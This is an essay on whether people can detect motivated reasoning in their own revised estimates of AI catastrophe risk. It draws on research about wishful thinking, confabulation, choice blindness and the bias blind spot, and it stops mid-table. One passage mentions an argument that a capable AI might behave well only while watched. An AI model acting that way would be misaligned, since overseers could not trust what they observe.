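# Can you tell whether your own change of mind about AI risk was motivated?

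## What a motivated revision is, and why it is hard to see

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose result depends partly on what the reasoner wants to be true, usually without the reasoner intending it. Psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in people judging their health, talents and politics. Many people who follow artificial intelligence now have a catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Motivated reasoning may affect this estimate too. A high estimate is unpleasant to live with, so people who hold one have a reason to want it lower that has nothing to do with AI.

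Ana, an invented example, starts a month putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30%. She reads a good deal, talks to a few people, and ends the month at 10%. In the same month she starts sleeping better. Her revision is comforting, in that she is relieved to have made it, but her sleep doesn't show whether it was also motivated, because a well-founded drop would help a frightened person sleep too. She may even have started sleeping better first, for some unrelated reason, and then found the arguments for disaster less convincing because she was no longer going over them at three in the morning.

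### A definition by comparison

Most later work starts from the account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. People who want a certain conclusion still try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and they believe it "only to the extent that reason permits". For example, a student who hopes to do well at university recalls more past successes than failures, perhaps adds a theory about why someone with her personality is bound to succeed, and then feels entitled to conclude that she will.

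Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls the feeling of entitlement an illusion of objectivity. The student does not notice that she used only part of what she knows, or that if she had wished for something else, she would probably have used another part and might have justified the opposite conclusion.

We can therefore define a revision as motivated to the extent that, with the same evidence, it would have come out differently if the conclusion had been unwelcome. Suppose Ana had the same articles, conversations and starting beliefs but dreaded the lower number, perhaps because she had just left a good job to work on AI risk and told everyone why. If she would still have gone all the way to 10%, her wish for a lower number had no effect on the revision, even though she liked the result. If she would have stopped at a higher number, the wish caused part of the drop.

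Experimenters can make this comparison because they study many people. Kunda describes an experiment in which heavy and light caffeine drinkers read an article linking caffeine to disease. The heavy drinkers found it less persuasive and its methods less sound. When the article said that caffeine protected against the disease, the light drinkers were more sceptical. Ana has only one month of her own reasoning to examine, and she can't observe how she would have reasoned if she had hated the number 10%.

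The meaning of "motivated reasoning" has narrowed somewhat since 1990. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers now usually keep the term for cases in which a directional goal dominates the wish to be accurate. By that definition, a slight push on an otherwise careful judgment might not qualify, but for Ana the size of the push matters more than the label. They also treat the two goals as separate, so a person can badly want both the truth and good news, as most people probably do when they consider whether the world will end.

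### Ana's arithmetic

A change of mind is easier to divide into parts using odds than using probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 30% is odds of 0.43 and 10% is odds of 0.11. Moving from 30% to 10% therefore divides the odds by about 3.9. Each piece of evidence also multiplies or divides the odds by some number, which statisticians call its Bayes factor.

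Suppose that what Ana read and heard justified halving her odds, from 0.43 to 0.21, or a probability of about 18%. She went to 10%, so something else divided her odds by a further 1.9. If that was the wish for comfort, it moved her about as much as the evidence did. But other combinations of evidence and wish would also have brought her to 10%.

| Change in the odds that the evidence justified | Estimate on the evidence alone | Further change from motive | Final estimate |
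|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 3.9 | 10% | None | 10% |
| Divide by 2 | 18% | Divide by 1.9 | 10% |
| None | 30% | Divide by 3.9 | 10% |
| Divide by 6 | 7% | Multiply by 1.6 | 10% |

In the last row, Ana's motive worked against the revision, so she ended up more worried than her reading warranted. Her experience may be much the same in all four cases. Her estimate used to be 30%, she read some things, and now 10% seems right. She experiences only the total change, and she can't tell from it how much came from her reading and how much from her motive.

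The 18% in the second row is where Ana's reading, fairly weighed, would have taken someone who began at 30%. It may differ from the true probability of catastrophe, because her reading may have been lopsided and her 30% may have been too high from the start. If a well-informed person with no stake in the matter would say 8%, the motivated 10% is closer to that figure than the unmotivated 18%. Evidence about whether Ana's revision was motivated is therefore at best weak evidence about whether her estimate is accurate, and the reverse is also true.

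### Uneven scrutiny

A wish could divide someone's odds by 1.9 without their noticing if, as the psychologist Thomas Gilovich proposed, people test a claim differently depending on whether they want it to be true. When they want it to be true, they ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?", and they usually can, since almost any claim has some support. When they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they usually don't have to, since almost any body of evidence has a flaw somewhere.

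Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested the idea on a well-known logic puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). In the original puzzle, people see four cards showing, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, the only cards that could break the rule. About one person in five gets this right. Most leave out the 7, apparently because they look for cards that fit the rule rather than cards that could disprove it.

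In the first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire and learned from their answers whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", meaning the strength and changeability of their feelings. Each student then tested a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, using four cards that stood for four of the men. Some tested the claim that everyone high in lability had died early, and others tested the same claim about everyone low in it. Of the 24 students whose claim linked their own type to early death, 11 chose the right pair of cards, compared with 2 of the 20 whose claim was about the other type. A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes instead of early death. Among students testing an insulting generalisation about their own group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. Flattering generalisations about one's own group gave no advantage, so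 familiarity with the stereotype does not explain the result.

These are small samples, and later work with the method has produced less tidy results. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used a variant of the puzzle with pundits' claims about the 2012 American presidential election. There, the effect depended on the combination of the reasoner's ideology, the winner that the claim predicted, and whether the test came before or after the vote. Still, motivated reasoning in the 2002 experiments led students to the right answer. Those who wanted the rule to be false reasoned better because they looked for the card that could falsify it, which was the correct card. Dawson and colleagues point out that these students were thinking something like "this can't be right", and had not become better at logic.

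Ana runs into trouble when she uses both questions in the same month. Say she reads some essays with the reassuring argument that AI systems follow instructions well and will go on doing so, and others with the alarming argument that a capable system might behave well only while someone is watching. On an easygoing reading, the reassuring essays would divide her odds by 4 and the alarming ones would double them. On a hard reading, the reassuring essays would divide her odds by only 2 and the alarming ones would not change them. Whether she is easygoing with everything or hard on everything, her odds halve and she ends up at 18%. If she is easygoing with the reassuring essays and hard on the alarming ones, her odds fall by a factor of 4 and she ends up at about 10%.

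No single step in that last reading is a mistake, and every flaw Ana found in the alarming essays may be real. Dawson and colleagues observe that both standards are respectable, and that American law uses a strict one in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials. So if Ana asks whether she was being reasonable about a given essay, she can truthfully answer yes. The bias lies in using different standards for different essays, and she never applied both to the same one.

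Ana's hard work doesn't rule out a motivated revision either. The caffeine drinkers with something to lose still told the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, which suggests that they read closely, but they rated all of it lower. Kunda concludes from this and similar studies that people can think through evidence thoroughly and still be biased toward a particular conclusion. Ana's month of serious reading is good evidence that she cared about the answer, but it does little to show that she had no preferred answer.

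### Does dread produce comforting beliefs?

Economists and psychologists had long assumed that people believe comforting things to feel less afraid, but the laboratory evidence was mixed. Most experiments had offered people a prize or something else they wanted, and tested whether they were overoptimistic about getting it. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) instead gave people something to fear.

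In their first experiment, 60 participants in Amsterdam watched a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock in the next few seconds, at a strength the participant had earlier rated as painful. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and a correct answer could earn them money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. Three further experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the visual task. The experiments measured wishful thinking as the gap in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns.

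Across the four experiments, with 1,114 participants, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap ranged from about 4 points with shocks to about 17 in one of the experiments with money, and it widened in every experiment as the patterns became harder to make out. Higher pay for correct answers, in some versions 200 times higher, made people slower and, by their own report, more attentive. It narrowed the gap only in a dot-counting task, where extra effort could produce better evidence, and only for some of the people who did count. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the gap was 14 points when the money was framed as losses, but it disappeared when the same sums were framed as gains, and people leaned slightly towards pessimism.

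Fear itself does not seem to explain the errors. If it merely made people sloppy, average accuracy should have been lower under threat than in the neutral condition, but it was barely lower. When the threat was tied to the tilt that was not on the screen, the same wish pushed people towards the correct answer. The threat therefore biased what participants believed on each trial but had little effect on their average accuracy, which illustrates the distinction between motive and accuracy.

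The experiments suggest that the prospect of harm can bias people towards comforting beliefs even when they are paid for accuracy, and that this bias is largest when the evidence is least clear. How far this applies to Ana is uncertain, because she revised her estimate over weeks rather than in a fraction of a second, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes depend heavily on context. Adding 8.3 points to her estimate as a correction would therefore be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to assume that extinction, as the largest possible loss, must produce the largest bias. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds made people more anxious but had no statistically detectable effect on their wishful thinking.

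### Why AI catastrophe leaves room for it

The evidence about AI catastrophe is extremely unclear. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives a standard account of when to trust judgments about such evidence. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, wrote it with Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. A nurse who senses that a premature baby is falling ill meets both requirements. A stock picker does not, because any reliable public cue would already be reflected in the price. Long-range political forecasters don't meet them either. In Philip Tetlock's study, which ran for some fifteen years, highly educated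 experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Ana's estimate is harder to check than those forecasts. Tetlock could wait and see who was right. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to learn from it. Each year without it is also nearly as likely if the risk is 10% as if it is 30%. Ana reasoned her way through the essays, so her estimate is not pure intuition, but she turned a month of arguments into a number by going with what seemed right. A commenter on the online post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* makes a similar point about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Beliefs that feel good get corrected when something proves them wrong, and that seldom happens to beliefs about how hard alignment is.

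How confident you feel doesn't show whether your revision was motivated. According to Kahneman and Klein, no subjective marker separates a sound intuition from an unsound one, and people's confidence often reflects how consistent their information is rather than how good it is. If someone reads unevenly and discards the alarming essays, the remaining ones will be very consistent with each other, so the new 10% may well feel firmer than the old 30% did.

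Motives can also push people towards alarm. Some participants in the shock and loss experiments leaned towards expecting the worst, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism, in which people brace for bad news so that it hurts less. Anxiety also keeps people's attention on what they fear. And someone whose friends, work or self-image are tied to taking AI risk seriously may find a lower estimate more threatening than a higher one. Ana's 30% could itself have been partly motivated, in which case her comforting revision might have undone an older bias instead of adding a new one.

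### The dispute

People disagree about whether Ana can find out how much of her 3.9 came from the wish. Some think she can't do it by introspection, because she can't observe the processes that produced the estimate and is likely to confabulate, that is, to give a sincere but false account of her reasons. The bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people, makes that account more convincing to her. Others find this far too gloomy and think people often do know how they reached a judgment. Engelmann and colleagues found weak evidence for this second view. After they excluded participants who had struggled with the instructions, people who described themselves as defensive pessimists showed less wishful thinking. A third view is that Ana would do better to spend the time checking the arguments, because a wish is hard to tell apart from an honest prior belief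 and a motivated estimate may be correct anyway. Whichever view is right, there is still the practical question of whether structured self-questioning, a trusted critic or a written record of forecasts could help Ana notice what she misses when she simply asks herself.

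## The view that looking inward cannot reveal the motive

If a friend asks Ana why her estimate of AI risk fell from 30% to 10%, she can answer straight away. She'll sincerely mention an essay that impressed her and a conversation with an engineer. People who think introspection can't reveal a motive believe she reaches her answer much as her friend would, by considering what might plausibly lower somebody's estimate.

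### Explanations an outsider could have given

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

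Another of their experiments is closer to Ana's case. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm teacher found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that their feelings about the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Ana believes that reassuring essays made her less afraid. If wanting to be less afraid had made the essays look better, she might well still give this account, mistaking the effect for the cause.

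People also report being influenced by things that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib for some of the students made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had added to the scene's emotional effect. So the essay Ana remembers as persuading her may have influenced her less than she thinks.

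Sometimes people don't notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment from 1970 in which Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believe they chose freely to write such an essay typically move towards the view they argued for, and these students did. But when Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. Ana has at least noticed that her number fell.

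Nisbett and Wilson reasoned that if people have any inside knowledge of their reasons, their explanations should be more accurate than those of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with women who read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then rated the applicant in four ways and estimated how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. Outsiders who had never seen the file made the same estimates from a one-line description of each factor.

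The results in the table are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of estimates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the readers rated | Readers' explanations compared with outsiders' guesses | Readers' explanations compared with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

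The readers explained their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that good academic credentials make a person seem clever. For the other three ratings, where common knowledge is a poorer guide, the readers' explanations were almost worthless, and the outsiders' were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories about what affects people. A man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

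Critics have disputed the statistics in this experiment, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection drew the wrong lesson from it because they misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson had reservations of their own. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In several experiments, the factor people overlooked may have been only one cause among several, so the reasons they gave could have been real ones too. And the studies don't show that people could never get it right, for instance if they had been trained to pay attention and were interrupted in the middle of a judgment. But they do suggest that people are often wrong even seconds or minutes afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall further with time, as people forget what was in front of them and fall back on stock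 explanations, and Ana is trying to explain a whole month.

### Defending a choice nobody made

The stocking survey could show that position mattered on average, but not that any particular shopper was wrong, because that shopper might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by using a card trick. In their experiment, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table, and on some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly slid over the photograph the participant had turned down.

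People noticed 13% of the switches when they happened, and at most 26% even counting those they later said they had suspected. They noticed somewhat more when they had as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

For Ana, the explanations matter more than the missed switches. Raters who did not know which explanations were for switched photographs found no difference in certainty, emotion or detail between those and the rest. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn, so participants sometimes gave their real reason. But neither listeners nor the participants themselves could have relied on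 confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a confabulated one.

In a later study, *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas instead of faces, and people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. These are all trivial matters, and people might know their own minds better on moral questions. To find out, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be free to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

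When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a patch of glue had pulled off a slip of paper, so that two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should. People corrected slightly under half of these reversals, and 69% of them left at least one uncorrected. Many argued clearly for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. People noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than the rest.

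In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) retested participants later to see whether such results could be dismissed as inattention with no lasting effect. Participants marked their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read their answers aloud and state what they meant, while the other half also had to explain why they held those views. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own in the first experiment, with 140 people, and 50% in the second, with 232.

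All the participants then filled in a paper survey with some of the same questions, and did so again about a week later. When people had accepted an altered answer, their new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. For questions with unaltered answers, the figure stayed between 11% and 17%.

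Across both experiments, accepting an altered answer and only reading it out shifted people's opinions by about 17 points on a 100-point scale, and explaining it added roughly another 10. Talking for longer made no measurable difference. People who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the altered ones than the others did, though this may have been chance, so having to explain did not make them easier to fool. But once they had accepted a false answer, defending it seems to have helped turn it into their real opinion. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, Ana may become more attached to 10% by writing three paragraphs in its defence, whether or not they contain the reasons that led her to it.

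In a much larger experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered answers to an online survey shortly before the 2015 presidential election in Argentina. The roughly 2,500 people whose answers were altered missed 55% of the alterations, a rate similar to that in Sweden. Yet people were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they didn't ask to change the altered ones. Rieznik and colleagues take this to mean that people had detected the problem without being aware of it. If so, a person's confidence in an answer may be some evidence of where it came from. But the lower confidence could also have arisen because the survey placed every altered answer fairly close to the middle of the scale, and people tend to be less confident about lukewarm opinions anyway.

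Rieznik and colleagues also told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% of them changed their voting intention, compared with 4% of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could be chance. In a smaller, face-to-face version, some participants said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. So there are limits to how far a false answer can move someone. An opinion about one policy may be easier to plant than a commitment tied to friendships and feelings, and a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe might resemble either.

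Nobody secretly switched Ana's essays, and none of these experiments involved a wish for comfort. They show that a sincere, detailed and confident explanation can be false, but not how often such explanations are false when nobody has deceived the person giving them.

### Looking for bias in the wrong place

A friend who heard about Ana's month would probably suspect wishful thinking, because most people know that fear makes good news attractive. Ana knows this too, so if people explain themselves by applying common theories, she could apply this one to herself and judge her motive about as well as the friend. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) explains why she probably won't.

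When people wonder whether they are biased, they search their own thoughts for signs of it. They usually find none, because the processes that bias a judgment mostly run outside awareness. They do find the arguments that convinced them, and perhaps a time when they accepted bad news they would rather have rejected, and they treat this almost as proof that they were fair. But if a colleague says she has looked inward and found no bias, they treat her claim as unproven and judge her by whether her conclusions suit her. Pronin and colleagues call this difference the introspection illusion.

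People under this illusion still readily admit to wishful thinking in general, and to having been guilty of it in the past. But they don't see it affecting the judgment they are making now. Pronin and colleagues point out that if they did, they would already have adjusted the judgment until it seemed right. Ana can therefore say honestly that she's as prone to wishful thinking as anyone else and that her move to 10% wasn't a case of it.

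People also tend to feel that they see the world as it is, which strengthens this effect. They expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and when someone disagrees, they look for something that has distorted that person's view. Ana, now at 10%, may notice that a friend still at 30% works for an AI safety organisation and has a reputation to protect, but she may not ask what a friend at 3% would notice about her.

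Pronin, Lin and Ross first studied the resulting bias blind spot in 2002. They gave Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, or letting self-interest shape one's opinion of the greater good. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each tendency, and gave themselves lower ratings. In further studies, students rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, and airline passengers did the same with their fellow passengers.

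In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) studied what people consult when they rate how biased they or others are. Harvard students rated either themselves or other students and reported how they had done it. Those judging themselves relied more on looking inward for the relevant thoughts and motives, while those judging others relied more on how people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler also had some students read about the limits of introspection, including how much of judgment happens outside awareness. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their peers.

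That is encouraging, because it suggests that the blind spot comes partly from a mistaken belief about introspection, which reading can correct. But a student who now rates herself as average has not necessarily found a bias in her own thinking. She may have reasoned that searching her own mind was worthless and that she should assume she is like everyone else. This is sensible, and it requires her to know nothing about her own case except that she is human.

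A bias rating can be accurate in level, giving about the right amount of bias overall, or accurate in tracking, going up when the person really is more biased. The reading may have improved the level without improving tracking. Suppose Ana read that people in her position typically let the wish for comfort divide their odds by 1.5, a number I invented because nobody has measured it. She could multiply her odds by 1.5 to compensate, moving from 10% to about 14%. If the evidence on its own justified 18%, she would now be closer to it. If it justified 10% and no wish was involved, she would have moved away from the right answer, and if it justified 7%, she would have made an existing error worse. She would make the same correction in all three cases because she still can't tell which one she is in.

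### Whether ability helps

Ana might hope that being clever or careful would make her an exception. West, Meserve and Stanovich tested this in 2012, and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) summarises their results. As in the earlier studies, people read descriptions of well-known errors of judgment and rated themselves and the average person. West and colleagues also collected the participants' scores on an American college entrance test, on questionnaires about how much they enjoy thinking and how open they are to opposing evidence, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents.

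People who scored higher on these measures had larger blind spots. West and colleagues found that these people generally did no better on bias tasks, which counts against the explanation that they were right to think themselves less biased.

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that the size of people's blind spots was largely unrelated to intelligence, decision-making skill, and personality traits related to self-esteem. They wrote 27 questions about different biases, tried them on 172 people online, and kept the 14 that worked best together as a scale. A person's score is the average gap between the rating they give the typical American and the rating they give themselves. Scores were stable when some of the same people took the test again about a week later. Mandel and colleagues reported that people with higher college-test scores in mathematics had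 slightly smaller blind spots.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they asked about different biases. West and colleagues asked about errors in reasoning about numbers and probabilities, while most of the 14 questions concern social and motivational biases, which are closer to a wish for comfort. Both studies also relied on self-reported test scores. It would therefore be wrong to tell Ana that intelligence makes the blind spot bigger, but there is little sign that intelligence makes it much smaller.

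Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a larger blind spot gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias. That makes sense if they thought mostly other people needed the help.

In the second political experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people with higher Cognitive Reflection scores corrected more of the altered answers, which is some evidence that ability helps. They may simply have had a better memory for what they had just marked, and Strandberg and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Noticing that someone else has changed your answer is also a different task from noticing your own motive for changing it. Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Dan Kahan in which people with higher scores on the same test were more prone to politically motivated reasoning. If both findings hold, reflective people are better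 both at catching changes others make to their opinions and at defending opinions they would like to keep.

### How much of the blind spot is real

The basic effect has replicated well. Chandrashekar and colleagues found it in 2021 when they repeated the original studies, registering their plans in advance. Mandel and colleagues also found it in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. In the first experiment, people rated others as more biased than themselves on all 14 Scopelliti questions, averaging 4.7 for others and 4.2 for themselves on a seven-point scale.

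Two of those questions, on ignoring bad news (the ostrich effect) and on being harder on evidence that goes against one's beliefs, describe things Ana may have done. The gaps on these questions were among the smaller ones, at about a quarter and a third of a point. The gap for taking credit for success was about three-quarters of a point, so people apparently find that harder to admit. At the end of the questionnaire, Mandel and colleagues told participants that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves better than average, and asked how an objective measure would rate them compared with their own answers. About 58% expected it to agree with them. The rest were split almost evenly between those who thought they had rated themselves too favorably and those who thought they had been too modest.

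Mandel and colleagues doubt, however, that the gap is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, and are then asked whether the average person shows it. A cooperative participant will say yes, having just been told so. The statement implies much less about the participant personally, so self-ratings leave more room for disagreement. If this explanation is right, most people should rate others above the middle of the scale, and self-ratings should vary more than ratings of others. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of people gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while 50% gave themselves one. This explanation did best of the three that the researchers tested. They also noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet replicated the finding that people use introspection to judge themselves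 and general behaviour to judge others.

If they are right, the blind spot is weaker evidence against Ana. Part of the gap would come from how the questions are worded, and people would be less deluded about their own fairness than the early studies suggested. But it wouldn't follow that introspection works, because even if Ana rated herself exactly as biased as everyone else, she still couldn't find the effect of a wish on one estimate.

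### Checking reasons with the mind that produced them

Suppose Ana decides to check whether her change of mind was motivated. She writes down her reasons for going to 10% and goes through them one at a time. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in the essay *Distrusting Reason* that this may not help. People who rationalise find reasons for what they are already inclined to believe, and they have to check those reasons with the same faculty that found them. If their reasoning was biased towards a conclusion the first time, it may be biased the same way the second time, and the reasons will seem sound again.

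Kornblith has developed the argument in two later books, and *Putting Reasons in their Place* (Gascón, 2020) sets out the main steps. Reflection is itself a mental process, which may be reliable or unreliable, so reflecting on a belief doesn't necessarily make it more trustworthy, though many philosophers have assumed that it does. We need evidence to tell whether reflection is a good check. Kornblith thinks that the evidence, including Nisbett and Wilson's, shows that people often don't know where their beliefs came from and often can't find out by reflecting. Reflection may even do harm, by leaving someone "more confident, but no less misguided".

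On Sunday afternoon, Ana still finds the reassuring essays sound and still sees the flaws in the alarming ones. If she held the two groups to different standards before, she is probably doing so again, because she would still like the answer to be 10%. She is now also asking whether she has been fair, and she would like that answer to be yes. She looks for signs that a wish changed her mind but finds only arguments, and by evening she trusts her estimate more than she did that morning.

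How much Ana should be reassured by finding no motive depends on how often she would find none even if a wish had been at work. Suppose she would find nothing 95% of the time if her revision was unmotivated and 90% of the time if it was motivated. If she started the afternoon thinking the two were equally likely, she should end it putting the chance that she was motivated at 49%. If introspection caught a real wish half the time, the same empty search would bring that chance down to 34%. These percentages are made up, and no experiment has supplied real ones for a case like hers. The pessimistic view is that finding nothing is almost equally likely whether or not she was motivated, so it should barely change her estimate.

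She also shouldn't become more confident that her change of mind was motivated just because she looks for a motive and finds none. On this view, that result would only be poor evidence that she had no motive. The literature on confabulation doesn't show that a comforting change of mind must have been motivated.

Kornblith's argument also doesn't show that checking your own reasoning is always useless. People who add up a column of figures twice use the same faculty both times, but they still catch mistakes because they are unlikely to make the same slip in the same place twice. Rechecking fails when whatever caused the error is still there. A wish for comfort may well be that kind of cause, since it could easily last from one week to the next, but how long it lasts and how strongly it affects the second check are empirical questions that the argument can't settle.

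Gascón accepts most of what Kornblith says about reflection but thinks that the reasons people give can still justify their beliefs. He distinguishes the reasons that explain why someone holds a belief from the reasons that justify it. The experiments show that people are bad at identifying the first kind. It doesn't follow that the arguments they offer are bad. If Ana went to 10% because she wanted to sleep, and afterwards found a good argument for 10%, the argument is still good, and other people can examine it without knowing her motive.

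The pessimistic view also doesn't give her a reason to go back to 30%, because she had arguments for that number too and checked them with the same mind.

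## The view that people often know how they reached a judgment

When Ana says that an essay and a talk with an engineer lowered her estimate, she may be right. Defenders of introspection accept that it is fallible, but they think the famous experiments made it look worse than it is. They also think better methods show that people know things about their own judgments that an outsider could not have worked out.

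### What the older experiments left open

The philosophy paper *The Evil Demon in the Lab* points out that Nisbett and Wilson's article on their stocking survey gave no examples of the reasons shoppers offered for their choices. Writers still often retell the survey as a story in which shoppers praised the silkiness of the pair they had picked, although all the pairs were the same. The article doesn't rule out that many shoppers said they had picked at random, which would have been a fair account. Nisbett and Wilson also thought people might have favoured the pair they saw last. If so, shoppers who denied that position had mattered were less wrong than they seem.

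Identical stockings also gave people very little to introspect about. Ana read arguments that differed a great deal, and people may know better why they chose something when they had a reason to choose it. Someone who gives a wrong explanation afterwards may have known the right one earlier and forgotten it, so asking later tests memory as well as introspection. Newell and Shanks critically examined the stocking survey in a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions.

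Another problem affects studies from the 1970s and 1980s that compared how much each feature of an option affected people's choices with how much people thought it did. The researchers assumed that everyone decides by giving every feature a weight and adding up the results. Suppose you choose homes by rent alone. A researcher who fits this rule to your choices may find some weight on size as well, because cheap homes tend to be small. When you say that you only looked at the rent, the researcher will count your correct answer as a mistake.

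Some direct evidence also supports introspection. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* cites experiments by Reyes and Sackur suggesting that people can sometimes tell how they directed their attention while searching a display, and whether they searched their memory one item at a time or all at once. And if you work something out step by step in your head, you normally know that you did.

### A hundred choices between homes

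In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what people know about their choices without assuming that everyone chooses in the same way. The five studies included 1,144 people. In three of them, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine features of each option. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

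Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had counted and how they had combined the features. Besides full weighing, the researchers asked about three shortcuts. A person can go by a single feature, count all the features she cares about equally, or note only which option is better on each feature and ignore by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gave six possible rules, and the researchers fitted all six to each person's choices. Only 40% of people used the full weighing that earlier researchers had assumed everyone used. To check the method, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and the shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

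| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for paid observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| People who reported the whole rule correctly (guessing would give 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

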